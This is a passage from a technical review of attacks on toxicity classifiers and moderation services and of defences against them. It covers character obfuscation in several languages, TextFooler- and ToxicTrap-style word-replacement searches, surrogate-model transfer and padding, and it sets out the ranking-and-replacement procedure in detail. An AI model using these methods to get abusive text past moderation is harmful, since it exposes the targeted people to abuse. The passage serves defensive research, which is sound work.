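Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022), in *MULTILINGUAL HATECHECK*, extended the tests to ten more languages. They fine-tuned XLM-T, a multilingual encoder pre-trained partly on tweets, on hate speech in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. Eight languages had tests for both added spaces and numbers in place of letters, and the model did worse on added spaces in seven of them. The gap was largest in Dutch, where the model caught 61.2% of cases with added spaces and 94.7% of those with numbers.

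The second figure is higher than the 80.0% for plain statements of hate in Dutch, so it can't simply measure how well the model reads numbers as letters. The model flagged a lot of text in general. In French, it caught 95.2% of hate written with numbers in place of letters, but it also flagged 77% of counter-speech that quotes hate.

In Korean, writers can alter the consonants and vowels inside each syllable block, and readers tolerate irregular spacing. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes KOTOX, a dataset built from 2,294 pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. A program applied two to four kinds of change to each pair. The researchers fine-tuned HateBERT on the altered texts and measured its error rate on texts with each kind of change.

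| Kind of change | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Similar sound | 0.27 |
| Similar appearance | 0.29 |
| Words written in another script | 0.29 |
| Changed spacing or order of syllables | 0.35 |
| Added symbols and emojis | 0.36 |

The differences are modest, and the table cannot isolate the effect of any one kind of change because every text contains at least two. HateBERT was also trained on English text, so it is a poor starting point for Korean. Still, the ranking agrees with HateCheck that disturbed spacing causes more trouble than many changes to individual letters.

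After fine-tuning on ordinary Korean sentences, the multilingual encoder XLM-R had an F1 of 95.06 out of 100 on ordinary text but 53.66 on altered text, which is close to guessing on a set that is half toxic. The altered sentences were still readable. Three native speakers restored 500 of them, and their versions scored 82 out of 100 on average for overlap with the originals, compared with 36 for a language model fine-tuned to restore such text.

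People writing in Chinese can replace a character with one that sounds the same, split it into its visible parts or use an emoji instead. In *ToxiCloakCN* (2024), Xiao, Hu and colleagues used a program to replace about 30% of the characters in 4,582 sentences. A BERT-based detector's macro F1, the average of its F1 on offensive and inoffensive text, fell from 0.625 to 0.582 with same-sounding characters and to 0.615 with emojis. These losses are small, partly because the detector wasn't very good to begin with. The program also took its replacements from general dictionaries, so it could change a harmless word and leave an offensive one intact.

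Fine-tuning on disguised text doesn't fully close the accuracy gap. In *MMBERT*, Xue, Dou and colleagues (2025) trained and tested several encoders separately on the ordinary and disguised sentences. BERT's accuracy was 87.8% on the ordinary set and 80.6% on the disguised set. ChineseBERT, which also receives information about each character's shape and pronunciation, reached 90.8% and 86.3%. Some of the difference between the sets may come from the choice of sentences, because Xiao and colleagues deliberately included many harmless ones that contain swear words.

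*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 current language models, not encoders, on texts in which the shapes of some characters had been altered. Accuracy fell by 4.4 percentage points when only the words that decide whether a text is harmful were altered, by 2.1 points when only the rest of the text was, and by 8.5 points when both were. Two annotators identified the original character in 99% of cases, so the changes hid very little from people.

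Across all conditions, the share of harmful texts the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of harmless texts they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points. Only 75.7% of the decisions that were correct on the original text stayed correct. Since overall accuracy fell by only 5 points, many wrong decisions must have become right. Altered characters hide abuse, but they also make the models' decisions less stable in both directions.

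### Do people really write like this?

Programs made most of the altered texts in these experiments, often with spellings unlike those people use. Le and colleagues used three such programs to alter more than 3,000 offensive words, then searched for the resulting spellings in 34 million comments on news sites. Only 7.1% of the spellings from the most realistic program appeared there, and less than 0.3% of those from the other two. On Reddit, at least 50 people had used about half of the most realistic program's versions of five common swear words. A classifier's recall on machine-made misspellings may therefore be a poor guide to its recall on misspellings written by people.

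But people alter words in many other ways. The same researchers collected over 600,000 altered spellings from 18 million sentences by grouping words that sound alike and differ by only a few characters. Writers repeated letters, added hyphens, inserted symbols or capitalised part of a word to make a pun. *CRYPTEXT* (2023) describes a searchable collection of over two million word forms from social platforms, sorted by sound. *Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) gathers 500 offensive Chinese posts from RedNote whose writers had replaced words with similar-sounding ones. The best language model in the study reached an F1 of only 0.672 on these posts.

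These collections prove that the practice exists, but not how common it is. Le and colleagues chose datasets that were likely to contain offensive language, and a count of different spellings doesn't show how often people use them. To estimate how much abuse gets through because of misspellings, a site would need to take a random sample of its own abusive comments and measure the share that contain altered words.

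Altered spellings that people really use can also be hard to read. Ye and colleagues inserted such spellings from social media into ordinary comments and asked crowd workers to judge each result next to the original. The workers approved 78% of the comments that passed an attention check (1,339 of 1,707). They rejected over 30% of the comments in which a word had lost letters or gained special characters.

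### Being understood and being detected

A disguise only helps a writer if readers can still understand it. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, describe this as a trade-off. If $d$ is the amount of alteration, $U(d)$ the share of readers who understand the message and $D(d)$ the probability that a detector flags it, an evader wants the largest possible value of

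$$U(d)\,\bigl(1-D(d)\bigr)$$

If 90% of readers understood a misspelt message and the detector missed it 10% of the time, the message would have a 9% chance of getting past the detector and being understood by a given reader. For a code word that the detector missed 80% of the time but only 10% of readers understood, the chance would be 8%, so the writer would gain nothing by using it, even though it evaded the detector eight times as often.

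To measure the trade-off, the researchers wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and altered one to five important words in each, using seven methods. This gave 700 texts. Seven language models had to decide whether each text contained misinformation and, in a separate task, restore the original words.

Replacing four words with code words hid the misinformation in about 80% of statements from GPT-4o-mini. Code words also quickly made the text obscure, as the model could restore the original in only 40% of cases after a single replacement. But it still flagged over 80% of statements with five misspelt words and could restore most of those words. Six of the other models did not all restore misspelt words as well, but every model still detected misinformation in most statements with four misspelt words.

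These results don't carry over directly to toxicity classifiers. Language models are trained on a lot of misspelt text, whereas the BERT models tested on HateCheck missed more than half of the hate written with numbers in place of letters. The study also didn't test human readers. A community that shares a code word may understand it even if a language model cannot, which would make code words more useful to abusers than they appear in the study.

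### Evasion, slang and typing errors

*Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction* (2019) distinguishes innocent spelling errors from those that writers make to deceive a filter. The distinction depends on the writer's intent, which a single comment rarely reveals. Someone who writes "stuuupid" may want to avoid a filter or to stress the word, and "stuipd" may be a disguise or a typo.

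*Evolving Hate Speech Online* (Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini, 2025) describes deliberate misspelling as an important reason why abusive language changes, but language also changes when nobody is trying to evade moderation. When the researchers ran models from a 2017 study on newer social media posts, accuracy fell from 90% to 76%. New slang, new topics and different labelling could all contribute to this, so the drop is not a measure of evasion.

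Nonstandard writing is also normal in many communities. For example, people often chat in Arabizi, which writes Arabic with Latin letters and numerals. The multilingual encoder caught 60.9% of hate in Arabizi, compared with 82.9% of hate stated plainly in Arabic script. That drop comes from a mismatch with the training data, whether or not the writer was trying to hide anything. The Korean researchers found real examples of altered text in reviews on Google Maps and travel sites, where the writer's purpose may not be abusive.

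Wang and colleagues warn against treating odd writing as a sign of harm, since dialect, mixed scripts and playful typography are not harmful in themselves. BERT made this mistake after training on HateCheck, when it misjudged a scholarship request because of the spaces between its letters. The writer's intent should not affect the toxicity score. An insult with an accidental typo is as rude as one with a deliberate misspelling, and a friendly comment with spaced-out letters is still friendly. Intent matters only when a site decides whether to penalise somebody for evading its filter, and spelling alone is poor evidence of intent.

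## What happens when words are replaced but the meaning stays?

A spelling checker can correct "stuipd", but it won't change a correctly spelt synonym. "Nincompoop" and "idiot" mean much the same thing, yet a classifier may score comments containing them very differently if its fine-tuning data has thousands of comments with "idiot" and hardly any with "nincompoop". Pre-training narrows this gap, because words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. To find out how much of the gap remains, researchers use programs that search for the replacements a classifier handles worst.

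### How a program searches for replacements

Many of these programs resemble TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) present in *Is BERT Really Robust?* TextFooler first measures how much each word matters by deleting it and scoring the text again. If $F(X)$ is the toxicity score of a toxic text and $X_{\setminus i}$ is the text without its $i$-th word, the importance of that word is

$$I_i=F(X)-F(X_{\setminus i})$$

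Suppose a comment scores 0.90. If it scores 0.35 without "idiot" and 0.89 without "really", the two words have importances of 0.55 and 0.01. The program starts with the most important word and tries replacing it with words of similar meaning. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech, or that change the sentence too much according to a separate similarity model. It repeats this with the next most important word until the classifier's decision changes or no words remain.

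Ranking words by their influence on the classifier makes a big difference. On one-sentence film reviews, BERT's accuracy at telling positive from negative fell from 86.0% to 11.5% when TextFooler replaced about one word in six. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words, chosen at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Success rates from such targeted searches therefore describe a worst case, and the random test is closer to the case of a writer who happens to choose an unusual word.

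TextFooler needs only the classifier's scores, but it uses an average of 166 of them for each of these 20-word reviews. A tester who can see inside the model needs far fewer. Training already calculates the gradient, which measures how much the loss changes with each number in a token's vector. The same calculation shows which words matter most and which way to shift their vectors. Developers can use it to look for the worst case. Testing with scores alone is closer to what an outsider could do through a public service. An ordinary commenter usually has even less information, because a site may show only whether the comment appeared.

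### Success rates on toxicity classifiers

Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, adapted this kind of search to toxicity classifiers. Their program, ToxicTrap, alters only toxic texts that the classifier has correctly flagged, and it succeeds only if the classifier then labels the altered text benign. A multilabel classifier scores categories such as insult and threat separately, so ToxicTrap must bring every toxic category below 0.5 and the "benign" score above it.

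The researchers tested two DistilBERT models on Jigsaw comments and a HateBERT model on the Davidson tweets. They describe the comments as coming from Wikipedia, but the number of comments and the labels match those of Civil Comments. ToxicTrap could replace words or change characters within them.

| | Comments, toxic or not | Comments, multilabel | Tweets, three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts caught before any change | 59.8% | 65.5% | 96.6% |
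| ToxicTrap's success rate | 99.3% | 98.8% | 72.2% |
| Success rate with synonyms only | 96.8% | 95.9% | 66.7% |
| Toxic texts still caught | 0.4% | 0.8% | 26.8% |
| Success rate after adversarial training | 60.3% | 71.7% | 11.2% |

The fourth row is calculated from the first two and includes the toxic texts that each model missed from the start. Synonyms alone account for most of the effect, so the weakness is not limited to spelling changes.

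The tweets were harder to disguise, probably because 83% of the training tweets are offensive or hateful. A model trained on them tends to predict "offensive" when the text gives little evidence. Only about 5% of the Jigsaw comments are toxic, so a model trained on those tends to predict "harmless".

Adversarial training helped much more on tweets than on comments. Bespalov and colleagues ran ToxicTrap again on each retrained model, which is a harder test than reusing the old altered texts. When they trained HateBERT on tweets altered by five other programs, but none altered by ToxicTrap, ToxicTrap's success rate fell to 6.1%. The model's macro F1 on ordinary tweets was also lower, at 0.685 instead of 0.730.

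Commercial services have the same weakness. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested TextFooler against Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and TweetHate, a RoBERTa classifier, using 120 hateful texts written by language models. All three had flagged the original texts. TextFooler changed 11% to 12% of the words and evaded detection 97% to 98% of the time.

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same rates for Perspective and TweetHate. They also found that, for OpenAI's service, the original threshold for selecting texts was lower than the threshold for judging the results, so 6 of the 120 texts counted as successes before the program changed a word. On a new random sample, success rates averaged only about 6 percentage points lower across the methods they compared. TextFooler still succeeded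 more than 91% of the time on hate speech from a newly generated dataset.

### Altering a text without the target's scores

Rusert and colleagues tested a situation closer to that of an ordinary user. Their program searched for replacements using the scores of a stand-in classifier, and they then ran the finished text through a different, target classifier. Before the replacements, the target classifiers caught between 54% and 69% of 240 offensive tweets. The replacements lowered these shares by 11 to 46 percentage points, depending on the stand-in, the target and the search method.

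Of the two BERT classifiers from SemEval-2019, the winner lost 26 points on average under the researchers' main method and the runner-up lost 37. Rusert and colleagues suggest that discarding function words again hurts the runner-up, because little context remains once the program replaces the offensive word. However, some of the damage came from misspellings. The program took its candidate replacements from word vectors partly trained on deleted tweets, in which the nearest neighbour of "despicable" was "dispicable".

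Attacks are less reliable when they are developed on a copy of a detector than when the attacker has direct access to the detector itself. Becker and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa to imitate each of three detectors, and the copies agreed with the originals on 92% to 95% of texts. When TextFooler altered a text until the copy no longer flagged it, the original detector also missed it in only 21% to 53% of cases. Using the copy's gradients raised the best rate for TweetHate from 51% to 64%. Many replacements evidently depend on peculiarities of one model, even when another model gives nearly the same answers on ordinary text.

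### Why accuracy can fall to zero

Some papers report that accuracy falls to almost zero on altered text, which can happen simply because they count only the alterations that fooled the classifier. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 texts right, and a program alters the texts and changes 40 of those correct decisions. Accuracy over all 100 altered texts is then 50%. If the researchers keep only the 40 successful alterations, accuracy is 0%, and it would also be 0% if only one alteration had succeeded.

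*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025, later revised) reports accuracy of this second kind. The researchers fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on two datasets: Jigsaw data with labels for the groups mentioned, which again appears to be Civil Comments, and ToxiGen, a set of statements about 13 minority groups generated by GPT-3. They then altered 7,400 texts per model, using gradients to choose replacement tokens.

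| | BERT, Jigsaw | RoBERTa, Jigsaw | BERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts successfully altered | 67.9% | 32.6% | 69.1% | 60.8% |
| Accuracy on those texts only | 0.06% | 0.21% | 0.20% | 0.09% |
| Estimated accuracy on all 7,400 | 27% | 62% | 13% | 25% |
| Gain from removing one head, in points | 50.5 | 70.4 | 23.6 | 23.5 |
| Gain from removing five heads, in points | 84.9 | 76.7 | 34.1 | 38.9 |

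The third row shows each model's accuracy on ordinary text minus the success rate. This assumes that the model had classified every successfully altered text correctly beforehand. By this estimate, RoBERTa would still classify about 62% of the altered Jigsaw texts correctly. Its advantage over BERT may be partly due to the test's design, because BERT proposed the replacement tokens for both models.

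### Removing one attention head

The last two rows of the table come from an experiment in which Furniturewala and Zubiaga set the output of each of the 144 attention heads to zero in turn and rescored the successfully altered texts. On Jigsaw, removing a single head corrected about half of BERT's errors and 70% of RoBERTa's. When they chose the head using half of the texts and tested it on the other half, the result changed by less than one point.

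Removing heads needs no retraining, and on ordinary Jigsaw comments, removing two lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points for BERT and 0.6 for RoBERTa. But only 7.9% of those comments are toxic, and most of the altered texts were harmless ones that the models called toxic after the change. Furniturewala and Zubiaga therefore varied the share of toxic texts. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models gained on altered texts and lost on ordinary ones when two heads were removed. A negative loss means that accuracy rose.

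| | Gain, 10% toxic | Gain, 90% toxic | Loss, 10% toxic | Loss, 90% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 66.5 | 7.3 | 0.9 | 18.6 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 87.1 | 9.9 | 1.7 | 36.9 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 31.7 | 15.5 | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 27.3 | 38.4 | 2.4 | −1.0 |

Accuracy on a mixed set is a weighted average of accuracy on toxic and on harmless texts, so each gain or loss should change linearly with the share of toxic texts. Extending the lines to a set with only toxic texts gives a gain of about zero for both Jigsaw models, so removing the heads corrected false alarms on altered harmless comments but recovered practically none of the disguised abuse. On ordinary toxic comments, the same extension gives a loss in recall of about 21 points for BERT and 41 for RoBERTa, so this repair would leave a site that worries about evasion worse off. Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude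 that these heads specialise in detecting toxicity, which explains both results, because without them the model calls fewer texts toxic, altered or not.

Removing the most important head lowers the ToxiGen models' accuracy on ordinary text by only about half a point, compared with 5 points for BERT and 12 for RoBERTa on a balanced Jigsaw set. The researchers argue that toxicity in Jigsaw comments depends more on particular words, which one head can pick up, while ToxiGen's subtler statements require many heads. This is plausible, but the mix of toxic and harmless texts also explains much of the gap in recovery. With equal shares of both, removing two heads gains 36 and 49 points on Jigsaw and 24 and 33 on ToxiGen. Extending the lines to only toxic texts gives gains of about 14 points for BERT and 40 for RoBERTa on ToxiGen, so the method does recover some disguised abuse there.

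In both BERT and RoBERTa, the same head was the most vulnerable on both datasets. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute this to the architecture. However, both BERT models started from the same pre-trained weights, as did both RoBERTa models, so those weights could equally be the cause.

### Differences between target groups

Recovery also varied with the group a text mentions. For BERT on Jigsaw, removing two heads corrected 67% of the altered texts overall, but 50% of those that mention Black people, 58% of those that mention white people and all of those that mention intellectual or learning disabilities. The last figure means little because it is based on fewer than 30 texts, as are the figures for Buddhists, Hindus and bisexual people. On ToxiGen, gains ranged from about 10 points for statements about Chinese people to 43 for those about Native Americans. These figures are also uncertain,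 because each ToxiGen model had only around 700 altered texts for 13 groups.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga interpret the differences as unequal vulnerability. But recovery measures how many errors disappear when the heads are removed, so a group could have a high recovery rate whether the program had successfully altered many of its texts or only a few. On Jigsaw, removing the heads helps almost only harmless texts, so a group with a larger share of toxic texts in the sample would show less recovery for that reason alone. A fair comparison would give the program's success rate for each group, separately for toxic and harmless texts.

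### Does the altered text still offend?

Replacing a word is evidence of a classifier's weakness only if the correct label stays the same. It clearly does in one of Furniturewala and Zubiaga's examples, where changing "USA" to "us" in a complaint about the immigration system made a classifier label the sentence toxic. Their paper gives examples of this kind but no human ratings. Most of the altered Jigsaw texts were originally harmless, so raters would also need to check that the program had not inserted a real insult.

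Replacing words in a toxic text can remove the abuse. Rusert and colleagues point out that ordinary synonyms of an offensive word tend to be less offensive. ToxicTrap's own examples show this. In one tweet, it replaced a vulgar description of a concert tour with "lousy", and the classifier correctly labelled the result harmless. In another, one version of the program replaced an insult with "child". Both count as successful attacks. Automatic similarity checks don't solve this problem, because a sentence can stay on the same subject while losing its insult. Jin and colleagues also found their similarity measure less stable on texts of ten words or fewer, and many insults are that short.

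Human checks exist, but they are small and ask different questions.

| Study | Texts checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, film reviews | 100 | 92% kept the same label; average similarity 0.91 out of 1 |
| Jin and colleagues, pairs of sentences | 100 | 85% kept the same label; average similarity 0.86 out of 1 |
| Rusert and colleagues, offensive tweets | 50 | 62% kept the same meaning, 34% kept part of it |
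| Becker and colleagues, generated hate speech | 10 per test | 70% to 100% equally hateful, except after whole-text paraphrasing |

The first two rows don't concern toxicity, and a film review can stay negative after a change that would make an insult less offensive. Rusert and colleagues asked about meaning and readability but not offence, and they did not limit the check to tweets that had fooled a classifier.

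In the HateBench tests, the most common problem was that replacing words changed the target of the text. Words for groups, such as "gay" and "lesbian", are among those that influence these detectors most, so TextFooler often replaces them, and the result may no longer attack a protected group. Becker and colleagues found that a restricted version of TextFooler, which leaves such words alone, succeeded about 9 percentage points less often. Ordinary TextFooler succeeded slightly more often against OpenAI's newer moderation model than against the old one, but the restricted version succeeded 13 percentage points less often. The new model is therefore probably more robust than the ordinary test suggests, since some of its apparent mistakes were correct decisions.

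If $s$ is the success rate and $v$ is the share of successes that are still equally abusive, the rate of real evasion is $s \times v$. TextFooler's 96.6% on Perspective would fall to 77% if eight out of ten altered texts were still equally hateful. If that share came from a sample of only ten texts, the true share could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, and the rate of real evasion from 43% to 94%. Separate toxicity ratings of original and altered texts, like those Kurita and colleagues collected, would narrow that range considerably if they covered a few hundred successful word replacements.

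## Which defences restore accuracy, and what do they cost?

A site can defend against surface changes by repairing a text before classifying it, using a model that depends less on exact spelling, training the model on altered comments, or scoring parts of a text separately. The table shows which changes each defence addresses.

| Defence | Altered spelling | Added text | Replaced words | Main cost |
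|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Changes the rules anticipate | No | No | May garble harmless text |
| Character or byte input | Partly | No | No | Longer inputs |
| Adversarial training | Kinds in the training data | Kinds in the training data | Kinds in the training data | More false alarms, repeated retraining |
| Scoring by segment | No | Yes | No | False alarms on quotations and long texts |
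| Certified robustness | A few words | A few words | A few words | Thousands of model runs per text |

### Repairing the text first

Normalisation converts text to a standard form before the classifier processes it. A simple version strips accents, which greatly reduced the share of altered texts that got past RoBERTa. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, describe a fuller version for a BERT-style classifier that sorts Polish text into five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Their program replaces Greek and Cyrillic look-alikes with Latin letters, closes up spaced-out words, shortens runs of repeated letters and turns digits back into letters. It skips web addresses, email addresses and ordinary numbers, which these rules would garble.

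The researchers altered 520 prompts in six ways and ran the classifier with and without the repair. The classifier's macro F1 was 0.496 on the unaltered prompts. "Changed decisions" are category decisions that differ from those on the unaltered prompt.

| Change | Macro F1 | Macro F1 after repair | Changed decisions | Changed decisions after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
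| Digits for letters | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Added spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Missing accents | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several at once | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7% | 3.0% |

On average, the repair raised macro F1 by 6.9 points, recovering about three quarters of the loss the alterations had caused, and cut the number of changed decisions by two thirds. It needs no retraining and no extra run of the model. When a text had several changes at once, it recovered only about half of the loss. The program does not try to restore missing accents, so the figures for those stay the same.

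These results are probably optimistic, because Górski and colleagues wrote both the alterations and the rules that undo them. Three of the six alterations were also in the classifier's training data. The researchers call this a partly closed loop and do not claim that the repair would stop someone who adapts to it.

The test set also provides limited evidence about toxicity, because all 520 prompts are harmful and 97% involve crime. Without harmless comments, it cannot measure how often the repair makes them look abusive. Only four prompts count as vulgar, so one changed decision in that category can move macro F1 by a few points, which makes the share of changed decisions the steadier measure.

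It also matters when the software normalises text. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written text whose earlier version normalised both the training data and the incoming text. Normalising the training data was a mistake because it removed the altered examples the model could have learned from. The current version trains on raw text and normalises only the text it classifies.

### Byte-level models

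A classifier that takes bytes as input doesn't break misspelt words into rare pieces. Lees and colleagues tested how much this helped the Charformer model they built for Perspective. In English comments from Civil Comments, they replaced letters with lookalikes and sometimes deleted vowels, raising the probability of changing each letter from 0 to 50% in steps of 10 points. At 30%, only about 12% of six-letter words would keep all their letters, which is much heavier damage than most real comments contain.

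None of the models in the comparison had trained on text altered in this way, and they performed about equally well on unaltered comments. Charformer, which takes bytes as input, had the highest AUC at every level of alteration, so byte input reduces the loss in performance. But every model, including Charformer, got worse as the alteration increased.

Fine-tuning on comments altered at the 30% rate made a bigger difference. The AUC of Charformer, a byte model, returned to 0.860, its level on ordinary text. mT5-small, a larger model that uses word pieces, reached 0.845, still 0.021 below its result on ordinary text. Charformer evidently learned more from the same examples, though the test used the same kind of alteration as the training.

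Byte input slows a model because a text has several times as many bytes as tokens, and the computation in attention grows with the square of the length. Charformer halves the length of the sequence before the attention layers. In a comparison of training speeds, this raised the rate from 18.3 to 26.5 steps per second, and removing the part of the network that generates text raised it to 32.9. The larger version that Jigsaw deployed took about 200 milliseconds per request, and a smaller one took 45 milliseconds in load tests.

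Charformer was only slightly less accurate on ordinary English than Jigsaw's specially adapted BERT, with an AUC of 0.977 against 0.982. Input length may be a bigger problem. Lees and colleagues pre-trained Charformer on sequences of at most 512 bytes, or roughly 90 English words, whereas 512 BERT tokens hold about 400. A service that kept to that limit would be much easier to defeat by putting harmless text in front of an insult.

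### Restoring words from their context

Some disguises are real words, so neither a spelling rule nor byte input can resolve them. Kurita and colleagues cite "duck", which may be a bird or a disguised swear word. They trained a denoising model to distinguish the two uses from context. Their program altered 70% of the words in a large collection of web text and comments, and the model learned to predict the original words from the remaining letters and the surrounding text. A toxicity classifier then used the model's internal vectors as input.

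The table gives recall on toxic Wikipedia comments. "Altered words" covers scrambled letters, look-alikes and near-miss spellings, and "repeated phrases" is the mild padding that repeats harmless words from the comment. In the rows for altered training data, each model trained on the kind of change it was tested on, except in the "unaltered" column, where the models trained on both kinds.

| Model | Training data | Unaltered | Altered words | Repeated phrases | Both changes |
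|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 0.914 | 0.608 | 0.882 | 0.604 |
| BERT | Altered | 0.904 | 0.697 | 0.904 | 0.765 |
| Denoising model | Ordinary | 0.894 | 0.642 | 0.810 | 0.597 |
| Denoising model | Altered | 0.912 | 0.706 | 0.882 | 0.733 |
| Average of the two | Ordinary | – | – | – | 0.725 |
| Average of the two | Altered | – | – | – | 0.799 |

With ordinary training data, the denoising model caught more comments with altered words than BERT did, but fewer comments padded with repeated phrases. These differences cancelled out when a comment contained both changes. Kurita and colleagues suggest that the weakness against padding may come from the recurrent network that processes the denoised vectors, since BERT relies entirely on attention.

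Because the two models fail on different comments, averaging their scores raised recall on the doubly altered comments to 0.725. It also increased false alarms from about 420 with BERT alone to about 730 for every 1,000 toxic comments in the test, as calculated from recall and F1. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from flagging more comments overall, both toxic and non-toxic.

The average of the two models offered a better trade-off after they were trained on altered comments. It caught 34 more of every 1,000 toxic comments than BERT did, with about 20 more false alarms. On tweets, recall was 0.446 for BERT, 0.596 for the denoising model and 0.604 for the average. The site still has to run and maintain two models.

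### Training on altered comments

Adversarial training adds altered examples with their correct labels to the training data. Gröndahl and colleagues and Berezin and colleagues used it to recover most of the accuracy that classifiers had lost to padding, and it also reduced ToxicTrap's success rate. It needs no extra computation once the model is in use, but it works best on changes the developer has foreseen.

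In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) altered comments from a Jigsaw dataset in nine ways. Seven change words, for instance by swapping letters or using abbreviations, and two add distracting or authoritative-sounding text around the comment. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate BERT model on each kind of change and tested every model on all nine. Each model did well on the kind it had trained on and worse on almost all the others, in many cases no better than guessing.

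Kurita and colleagues attribute this narrow protection to the way swapping two letters breaks each word into different pieces. Although a person sees the same operation each time, training a model on "stuipd" does little to help it recognise "idoit". Even when BERT was trained on the kind of spelling change used in the test, its recall reached only 0.697, compared with 0.914 on unaltered comments. Repeated phrases follow a more regular pattern, which may be why training on them recovered most of the loss.

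The obvious defence is to train the classifier on every known kind of surface change. Kang and colleagues trained one BERT model on nine kinds at once, and its accuracy averaged 85.9%, compared with 62.8% for Detoxify's original model, which had no such training. But new kinds of change appear over time, and a model can forget old ones as it learns new ones. Training on the nine kinds one after another gave an average accuracy of only 78.3%.

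Kang and colleagues' own system, ContiGuard, reached 86.5% accuracy under these conditions. It keeps some examples of each earlier change and mixes them into later training. It also uses a large language model's notes on what an altered comment might mean, and without these notes accuracy was 82.0%. All nine kinds of change were in the training data by the end, so these averages do not measure protection against kinds the system was not trained on.

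Training on too many artificial changes can also make a model worse at handling real ones. Kang and colleagues tested their models on NoisyHate, which Ye and colleagues built from real people's misspellings. Models trained on 20% to 60% of the artificial examples did better there than models trained on all of them. The researchers' explanation is that real misspellings are milder, so a model that adapts too closely to the artificial set becomes less suited to real comments.

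In Kurita and colleagues' test, training on both kinds of change also lowered BERT's F1 on unaltered Wikipedia comments from 0.685 to 0.653. Recall barely moved, so most of the loss was in precision. False alarms rose from about 755 to 865 per 1,000 toxic comments. A site whose users rarely disguise abuse could easily lose more from the extra false alarms than it gains from better detection of altered comments. Removing attention heads avoids retraining, but on Jigsaw comments it recovered practically no disguised abuse.

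### Changing the pooling

Using mean pooling instead of the [CLS] vector might reduce dilution, but it lowered Baszta's macro F1 on the unfamiliar prompts. Górski and colleagues trained two versions of Baszta that differed only in this choice. On the unfamiliar prompts, mean pooling scored 0.606 and [CLS] scored 0.699. On validation data similar to the training data, mean pooling was slightly better, at 0.914 against 0.911.

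Neither set contained padding, and the second comparison is uncertain because it included few vulgar prompts. But a developer choosing by the usual validation score would have picked the version that did much worse on unfamiliar text. Mean pooling also tolerates less filler, so there is little reason to use it for this purpose.

Xiang, MacAvaney and colleagues (2021), in *ToxCCIn*, assumed that a post is at least as toxic as its most toxic passage. Their model gives every token a toxicity score and uses the highest as the comment's score. They also trained it on comments in which annotators had marked the toxic words. On a set drawn from Civil Comments, macro F1 rose from 0.813 for an ordinary [CLS] classifier to 0.891. The model wrongly flagged 12% of harmless comments, down from 33%, but recall fell from 96% to 90%.

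That result is surprising for a method in which a single token determines the label. The marked words probably explain much of it, since the model learned from them which words made a comment toxic. The researchers also included many harmless comments with words like "troll" or "stupid" in the test set, and such training should help most on these. In their error analysis, they still found that many false alarms came from negative words that were not toxic.

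Padding an insult with friendly words can still affect a classifier that takes the highest token score, because the insult's token vectors already contain information from those words when the last layer scores them. The software has to separate the padding from the insult before the model processes either to keep it out completely.

### Scoring a text in segments

Some recent evidence suggests that added text still causes errors. Based on Kang and colleagues' figures, Perspective classified about 87% of ordinary comments correctly, but only 64% of those surrounded by distracting words. Detoxify's original model fell from about 89% to 76%, and OpenAI's moderation service from about 84% to 81%. Perspective's drop is unexpected because earlier tests found that added words hardly changed its score for a short insult. Its 501-character limit may explain the drop.

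Scoring by segment addresses both truncation and dilution. The software splits the text, scores each part separately and combines the scores. Suppose a comment consists of the sentence "You are an idiot" and four friendly sentences about the weather. The insult scores 0.95 on its own and each friendly sentence scores 0.02. The mean is

$$\frac{0.95+4\times 0.02}{5}\approx 0.21$$

and the maximum is 0.95. At a threshold of 0.5, the site would miss the comment if it used the mean and catch it if it used the maximum.

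A softmax-weighted mean lies between the two. If $s_i$ is the score of segment $i$, the combined score is

$$S=\sum_i \alpha_i s_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{\beta s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta s_j}}$$

The number $\beta$ controls how much extra weight high scores get. When $\beta$ is 0, the result is the plain mean, and as $\beta$ grows, the result approaches the maximum. Kim and Park use the same kind of weighting in their MaBERT model, where learned scores determine each token's weight and [PAD] tokens get no weight. The table applies all three methods to the invented comment, with $\beta=5$.

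| Friendly sentences | Mean | Softmax-weighted mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

It would take about 100 friendly sentences to bring the softmax-weighted mean below 0.5. Several moderately hostile sentences all contribute to this mean, so it depends less than the maximum does on a single erratic score.

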